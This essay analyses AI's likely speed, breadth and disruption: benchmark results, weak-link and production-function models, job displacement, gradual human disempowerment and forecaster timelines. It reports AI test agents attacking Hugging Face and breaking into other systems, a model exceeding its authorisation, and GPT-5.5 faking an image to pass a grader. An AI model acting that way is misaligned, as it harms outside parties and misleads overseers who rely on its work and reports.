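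Some of the rise came from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a limit of $30 per project in the early tests. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until the first agent had fixed it. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, which also had a critic, so the models themselves have probably improved a lot.

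Test results also depend on who judges them. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but it then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, when the actual 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still do badly. We should probably be suspicious of any similar test that relies on AI judges.

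A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of jobs, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires talking to clients, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in tests like this are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

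To make its tests more like a real job, the research group Epoch AI has tried AI on the group's own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, in which the AI has to gather much of the context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 percent on average. The group later tested six models, including Fable 5.2, and found that none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

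Doing most of a task is often much less useful than finishing it. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports results for Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 office tasks. The best system, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4 percent on average but passed only 45.9 percent of the tasks. Someone still has to find the mistakes in the tasks it failed, which can take nearly as long as doing the work.

### Websites, mathematics and robots

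Much office work consists of clicking through software. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims leading results in using computers and browsers. It says the new system finishes Mind2Web, a test of everyday tasks on websites, 1.9 times as fast as its previous one. For many tasks, though, the rate of serious mistakes matters more than speed. In the joint essay in Asterisk, people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but would hardly ever send a customer to London instead of Paris. An AI system could do better than the agent on average and still make that kind of mistake too often for people to let it use a credit card unsupervised.

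AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives a best score of about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025, on a slightly different set of problems. These problems have known answers, so the test doesn't measure whether AI can choose questions worth asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also says that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. That is a lot of work for 30 hours, but mathematicians had already found the proof in the 1990s.

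AI is further behind in physical work, though it has started to improve. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of RoboDojo, a test in which an AI system uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Hinchcliffe reports that it scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent, in tests that Anthropic ran itself. A real robot would probably do worse than a simulated one, because its joints can wear out and it can hurt people.

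PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That would mean 40 failures per thousand parts, and whether that is good enough depends on how often people fail and how much a failure costs. Sorting parts in a familiar place is a narrow task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a broader test in which language models practise ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, then repeat them in rooms they haven't seen, though real homes would be harder still.

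### Weak links

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI speeds up nine of them 1,000-fold. Those nine hours shrink to about 32 seconds, but the tenth still takes an hour. The whole job now runs about 9.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only make it ten times as fast. The remaining hour is a weak link, a slow task that limits a process whose other tasks have become fast. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law:

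speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole job if that share goes 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
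| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 500 times |

Once AI is very fast, extending it to more of the job matters far more than making it faster. The effects could therefore seem disappointing for years and then arrive suddenly as AI takes over the last few tasks. Both sides in the Asterisk essay expect something similar in AI research itself. They expect that, until strong AGI exists, whenever AI takes over one part of the research, another part will hold up the rest, so progress will speed up but not dramatically.

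The kind of weak link also matters. If the tenth hour is a person's work, that person can now finish nearly ten jobs in the time one used to take. If it is an hour of waiting for glue to dry, a firm with enough space and glue can run hundreds of jobs side by side. Each customer still waits an hour, but the wait doesn't limit how many jobs the firm completes.

Economists use a more general formula, which they call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

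*Y* = [*aX*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*Z*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The terms are:

- *Y* is output, such as new medicines.
- *X* is the input that AI makes abundant, such as thinking.
- *Z* is the input that stays scarce, such as experiments on patients.
- *a* is the weight of *X*. If we set both inputs to 1 at the start, it is also the share of costs that goes to *X*.
- *ρ* describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 1, either input will do. When it is below zero, extra thinking can't make up for missing experiments.

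Hanson's rule for combining growth modes has the same form, but he used positive exponents, so a new mode could grow without help from the old one. If *a* is 0.9, and *X* rises 1,000-fold while *Z* stays the same, the formula gives:

| *ρ* | Elasticity | Output rises | Limit as *X* keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 816 times | none |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 501 times | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | 9.9 times | 10 times |
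| −4 | 0.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |

The row for −1 is the ten-hour job again. That example therefore depends on an assumption about how hard it is to do without the slow hour, and a different assumption can change the answer from 1.8 to 816.

When *ρ* is below zero, output eventually grows about as slowly as the scarce input, however fast the abundant one grows. Spending also moves towards the scarce input. In the row for −1, if each input earns what it adds to output, the scarce input's share of costs rises from 10 percent to 99 percent. William Baumol noticed the same pattern in the 1960s. Live music and teaching had become relatively expensive because their productivity had grown much less than manufacturing's. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, growth can stay steady for a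 long time as machines take over more tasks, because the remaining tasks limit it. If machines could do every task, growth could become explosive.

The logic is sound, but nobody knows the right value of *ρ* for AI. It probably depends on how long people have to adjust. Electric motors became much better substitutes for steam engines once owners had rebuilt their factories. A value of *ρ* measured over a few years could therefore make the limits look stricter than they would be over a few decades.

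### Can AI remove the weak links?

The formula treats *Z* as fixed, but a company losing a lot of money to one slow step would put its best AI systems to work on that step. If the step were an experiment, they might simulate it, build a robot to run it, or redesign the process so that the experiment wasn't needed.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could ease the limits that physical experiments place on research. With enough AI labour, scientists could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data, and good simulations could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science. As experiments became more valuable, people would move into running them, and robots would later take over that work.

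This reply is strong for the many experiments that waste effort, but weaker for those that are slow by nature. A perfectly designed trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years still takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result, and they would need long trials to show that the sign was reliable. Simulation has the same problem, because researchers have to check a simulated cell against real cells before trusting it.

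Robots could matter more than simulation because they would increase *Z* directly. In the past, factories that kept adding machines ran short of workers. If AI and robots could replace almost all skilled labour, machines could build more machines, mines and power stations without that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an industrial explosion. In early 2025 they wrote that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as a very drunk person, but they expected better AI to solve the problem of controlling robots and mass production to lower their cost. Their example is solar power, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

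Those figures imply that the price fell by about 27 percent each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same path, their price would fall to a tenth only after the total number ever built had grown about 150-fold. Solar power took decades to grow that much. AI could probably speed up the design of robots, but the first large factories would still need human builders, electricians and planning permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a fairly gradual start.

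Other weak links are rules and habits. The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to influence officials and cut red tape. It also argues that AI could learn about society without slow experiments on people, because a system that learned efficiently might discover a lot from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT already has each day. But conversations mostly show what people say, and to find out how a new tax affects savings, a government has to see what people do after it takes effect. Some delays are also deliberate. A court gives the accused time to prepare a defence, and AI could make that time unnecessary only if people agreed to change what they mean by a fair trial.

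Early signs suggest that some people are redesigning work around AI. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in such findings, and clients may use AI for projects that were already larger. But we would expect these findings if AI were starting to change what a job consists of, and that change matters more to how deeply AI affects work than the number of people who have tried a chatbot.

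### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the century since 1925 compressed into ten years. The first astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would still have thought and slept at their normal pace, so the decade would have been more like a normal century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

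They think AI will more likely than not cause at least this much technological progress within a decade of matching human researchers. Their model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In the model, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, but human research effort grows by only about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025. Their conservative forecast for the decade after AI matches people is fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total. They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but their forecast is still far above that.

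This allowance is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, which is false if *ρ* is below zero. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times the usual pace. With *ρ* at −1, unlimited thinking could just about achieve that in a field where experiments have a weight of one tenth. If the weight is one fifth, the limit is five times the usual pace, and raising AI research effort from 10,000-fold to ten million-fold would hardly help. The forecast therefore depends much more on how many experiments people and robots can run than on how many AI researchers there are.

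Another answer, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't set the pace. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, because researchers there can get a long way by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because they need expensive or slow experiments. If nine of ten equally important fields kept their usual pace and the tenth went 91 times as fast, the average would be ten times the usual pace.

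But an average like this treats progress in one field as a substitute for progress in another. Advances in mathematics don't make up for the lack of a drug for heart failure. Fields also depend on each other, so a new theory of batteries does little for transport until someone has found the materials, built the factory and tested the result in cars. If AI can match the best researchers, it seems quite possible that we could get a century's worth of ideas in a decade. Changing medicine, housing and transport by as much in the same decade would require physical work to speed up too, and there is much less evidence for that.

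### Replacement, reorganisation or uneven spread

AI's abilities are currently much more uneven than we would expect if it were like a species replacing another across its range. In that case, it would surpass people in nearly every kind of work at about the same time. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty, but also that AI couldn't yet take over Epoch's jobs. In the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on work that took people longer. They could finish some coding that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music.

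AI's uneven reach fits the comparison with a technology better. Electricity also spread unevenly, for practical reasons such as the age of a factory. With AI, the differences seem to depend on whether a computer can check the answer, how much context the work needs and whether the work is physical. But unlike electric motors, AI has improved at work it did badly. Its best score on the freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Today's uneven pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI will leave many kinds of work unchanged.

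Culture is probably the best comparison for how far AI's effects could eventually reach. Writing began with a few uses, such as keeping accounts, and eventually reorganised law, religion, science and trade, though many people never learned to read and some activities changed little. AI could do something similar without being better than people at everything, if people rebuild enough of their institutions around it.

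The species comparison would be more convincing if AI began catching up in its weakest fields without separate work on each. RoboDojo offers a hint of this, because a general model did better than most systems designed for robots, including on tasks Anthropic says it wasn't explicitly trained for. If general models did the same in real kitchens and workshops, AI's remaining weaknesses might disappear in quick succession. If each new kind of work still needed its own data, equipment and years of adjustment, AI would look more like electricity, even if it eventually spread as widely as writing.

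## How disruptive: displacement, overload and loss of influence

AI could cause three kinds of disruption. People could lose work or income (displacement), as weavers may when a mill owner installs power looms. Institutions could face more problems than they can handle (overload), as a parish may if many owners install looms in the same year and leave more families poor than it can support. People could also lose their say over what happens to them (loss of influence), as weavers do when the looms are running and they can no longer get their way by threatening to strike.

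How bad any of these gets depends on how fast things change compared with how fast people can adapt. Suppose a fraction *d* of employed people lose their jobs to AI each year, and each needs *T* years to find another. If this continues, the share of the workforce out of work because of AI settles at *dT*/(1 + *dT*).

| Workers displaced each year | Time to find new work | Workforce out of work because of AI |
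|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5 years | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6 months | 4.8% |
| 10% | 5 years | 33% |

The two middle rows give the same result, so slow change can do as much damage as change ten times faster if people take ten times as long to adapt. The United States experienced something like the third row after the Second World War, when its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Unemployment in 1947 was still only about 4 percent, though this slightly understates the disruption because many women left paid work as the men came home.

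Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model on the same idea, in which displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In their modest one, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by then. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* likewise has a central case in which AI spreads slowly enough for labour markets to adjust. But the simple formula assumes that there are other jobs to find. If AI could do those too, *T* would have no upper limit.

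### Work and wages

Even people who kept their jobs in the early Industrial Revolution waited a long time to benefit from it. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared British output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

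Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 before wages began to catch up. Allen argues that the new technology made capital more profitable, so owners took most of the gains and invested them. Once they had built up enough capital, wages rose with output. The economic historian Gregory Clark's estimates of wage growth before 1840 are higher, so the size of the lag is in dispute.

Wages caught up partly because owners with more machines wanted more people to run them. AI might not increase demand for workers in this way, since software could run the machines instead. So Allen's figures are good evidence that growth can leave most workers behind for two generations, but weaker evidence that their wages will recover afterwards.

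So far, the clearest sign of AI displacing workers is among beginners. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The first version of their study, a year earlier, put the relative decline at 13 percent. That version compared occupations within the same firms, so a bad year for a particular company can't explain the result.

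The 19 percent shortfall may have arisen because companies hired fewer young people, not because they laid them off, and those who weren't hired may have found other work. That could explain why another 2026 study found no spike in graduate unemployment. If a fifth of graduates would normally have gone into the exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall there affects about 4 percent of all graduates. If three quarters of those take other jobs, graduate unemployment rises by only about one percentage point. Those who took other jobs may still have ended up in worse ones than they trained for, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

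Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and beginners learn a lot from the people around them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers at a large company got more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. If remote firms find beginners harder to train, they may hire fewer of them in many of the same occupations that AI affects. The Stanford researchers checked for this in 2025 by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and the pattern remained. So remote work probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it. It would help to know whether firms that brought their staff back to the office still hire few beginners.

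The political effects may come before economists settle this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that what people blame for a layoff matters more than what caused it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. On this view, fear of losing work could cause strikes and political conflict while employment figures still look fairly normal.

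### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI realised about a week later that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

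Despite the pauses, another incident occurred on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the training run involved. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) that the company would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

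Governments acted later and mostly asked for voluntary measures. On 25 September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord, signed 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, has no legal force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a European law that took effect two weeks after the attack postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

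These events strained institutions but did not overwhelm them. Companies could stop training within weeks, partly because stopping requires no new law and the people in charge control the computers. But they also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again, while competitors had reason to carry on. A response time of 11 weeks is quick for a government, but it would be much too slow if serious incidents came every week, or if AI research sped up as much as some feedback models suggest it could.

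### How people could lose influence gradually

A society could cope with each incident and still lose control over where it was going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI system trying to take over. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people a fair amount of what they want.
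2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

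American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. Businesses depend on customers who have money, and most people get their money from work. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may lose out to firms that let AI make them. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers depend on AI even sooner.

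People could lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. If it grows tenfold and the wage share falls to 6 percent, workers still receive 60 units, but their spending influences a much smaller share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Wages may be a poor warning sign, because in their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

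Ideas have so far needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, as in the third inheritance channel, that limit would disappear.

States need people to pay taxes and to staff offices and armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The need for educated workers gave governments in South Korea and Taiwan a reason to invest in schooling, which helped both countries become democracies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing might also listen to its citizens less. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil,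 and its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes.

The fifth step is probably the most important, because it applies to the obvious remedy. If people lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and share out the money. This solves the economic problem but makes the political one more serious, because people then depend on the government for their income just when it needs them less.

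### Would the people in charge lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners, and AI could invest it for them. If they did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. On this view, a few people would probably end up with extreme power. The essay estimates that everyone losing control even though AI does what people want is perhaps a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

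This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring for people who own little, since *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Ownership also depends on courts and police enforcing it, and someone can keep formal power without having real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them.

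British kings did notice that they were losing power, though. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. The people who now run the leading governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to resist losing control, and they might be few enough to cooperate. If they had truthful AI advisers, they could learn of the danger early. A gradual process also gives everyone more time to understand it, and AI could help them respond. But people have to act while they still can, and most may have lost much of their ability to do so by the time the problem is obvious.

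Jedlička doubts that most people would wait that long. He thinks accounts like this one leave out resistance, which rapid technological change has often provoked. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 when their strike won rules on the use of AI. The response may also vary by country. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb a shock that caused serious conflict elsewhere.

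He seems right that people are unlikely to lose power quietly everywhere at once. But the Luddites lost, and the government needed thousands of soldiers to defeat them. If AI could do the work of soldiers and police, later rebels would face a state that no longer had to worry whether its troops would obey. Strikes likewise work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore probably have to come early to succeed.

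In gradual disempowerment, people would replace themselves with AI one decision at a time, rather than being outcompeted from outside by a more capable rival, as in the gorilla problem. Each decision might look sensible to the person making it, and the AI systems would not need goals of their own. Horses may be a closer comparison than gorillas. The number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 because engines took over their work. But unlike horses, people start with property, votes and the ability to see what is happening.

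Researchers look for a dangerous rival by testing what AI systems can do and whether they hide their intentions. To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would instead measure how much national income goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much of the culture people consume comes from AI. An AI system could pass every safety test and still raise these figures.

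### A slowdown in which most people stop working

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a possible cautious response, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the advice as slowing everything down, though Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

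The scenario in Rodriguez and Cox (2026) is a slowdown only in comparison with an intelligence explosion. By 2032 or 2033, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year, and governments have to limit growth to one doubling a year. World output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, compared with 37-fold in the entire twentieth century. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, compared with about half now.

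In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), people lose their work but not their income, because governments pay everyone a "citizen's dividend". The dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. This 64-fold rise is much faster than the economy's growth because the plan ties the dividend to computing power. If governments could pay it, displacement would cause little material hardship.

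Overload would be harder to prevent. Kokotajlo accepts that society would change more slowly than its technology because people would still think at their normal speed. But he expects AI assistants to help people adapt faster, so change would still feel very rapid to them. The plan keeps the fastest growth inside closely monitored economic zones and relies on trustworthy AI forecasters to help voters and politicians make good decisions. Astral Codex Ten admits that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good choices. Much of the plan depends on that assumption, so the scenario is better evidence that a managed transition is imaginable than that governments could carry one out.

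The scenario also shows why influence matters separately from income. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI systems share their aims, they give the systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such a handover could be good for people, because trustworthy AI might govern better than they do. But the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe would arise several years earlier, when most citizens had stopped working and lived on government payments. The plan offers some protection by spreading AI among competing companies and countries and making AI research public. How well citizens could defend their dividend would also depend on its legal form, because a payment that each new government could cut would leave them much weaker than owning a share of the computing power.

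## What forecasters expect, and which comparison each relies on

The AI Futures Project recommends waiting until 2040 for superintelligence, but expects it much sooner if nobody slows AI down. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

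Several other forecasts fall between these two. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Its latest figures are from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and its dates below are from July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Scott Alexander gives his view in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

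| Forecaster | Speed | Breadth | Disruption | Date or probability | Comparison relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Very fast once AI does AI research | All white-collar work | Lifland fears people could lose control within a year | AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for all white-collar work before 2028 | Recent AI trends and a feedback model |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Most cognitive tasks in the long run | Gradual | Many jobs where people do better for at least 50 years | Electricity and the internet |
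| Hanson | Economy doubles every few weeks | The whole economy | No single project races ahead | 2067 or 2075, by one way of counting | Arrival of farming and industry |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not part of the question | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Not part of the question | 80% before 2100; if so, median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | None in common |
| Metaculus | Not part of the question | A fixed set of tests | Not part of the question | August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, October 2032 for general AI | None in common |
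| AI Impacts' survey | Not implied by the date | Every task | Median 5–10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad | 50% by 2047 | None in common |
| Astral Codex Ten | Even chance that AI does half of knowledge work within 10 years of being able to do 90% of those jobs | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Not part of the forecast | 50% by 2034 | The personal computer |

None of the forecasters who name a comparison bases a date on the rise of humans over apes. The surveys combine answers from people who may have had very different comparisons in mind. A median of 2050 could come from one group thinking of electricity and another thinking of a feedback loop, even if hardly anyone in either group thought 2050 was the likely date.

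### Different questions behind the dates

The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the forecaster's beliefs about AI. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

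Definitions of general AI differ too. Metaculus requires a system to assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute excludes mainly physical occupations, but requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every other occupation. A system could pass either test and fail the other, so the 18-year gap between the two forecasts, 2032 and 2050, doesn't measure how much more optimistic Metaculus forecasters are.

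The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. A single forecaster who held both views would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they thought it more likely than not would be after 2050.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project had not previously been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, so we can't treat every change in them as a change of mind about the technology.

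Alexander separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its effects on society. He gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and an even chance that it will actually be doing at least half of that work within another ten years. Adding the medians puts the second milestone at about 2044, though medians don't add exactly. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. Someone could therefore expect general AI soon and still expect its effects to take decades.

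### The joint statement of November 2025

The two best-known camps agreed on more than the table suggests. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They published a joint statement in Asterisk that November.

They agreed that, until strong AGI arrived, people who lost a task to AI could probably switch to another. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. AI is already close to doing so on ARC-AGI-3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score rose from under 1 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September, or 99.9 percent with support software that OpenAI designed.

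In the statement, both sides also wanted outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and neither wanted current AI to control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could beat people at a programming test without being able to replace programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between doing well on a test and being able to do the job, but they think it is smaller, and they treat some tests as important evidence of how soon AI could automate its own development. They also expect that people will be unable to control strong AGI unless developers have trained it to share human aims, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other safeguards.

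Part of the agreement now looks out of date. In 2025 everyone involved thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would still look much the same early that year. The median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have shortened their timelines as much, the two sides now also disagree about the next two years.

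### Why the dates moved in November 2026

The main reason was a report by METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The computing power used for training had not grown any faster, so it could not explain the faster rise in scores.

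Public data had shown no similar speed-up by September. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This weakens the earlier evidence that AI was writing most of Anthropic's code without greatly speeding up progress.

Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had given a speedup this large less than a 4 percent chance by November. They then extended several trends, including how often AI does research tasks without help, and got dates from early 2027 to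 mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. But most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

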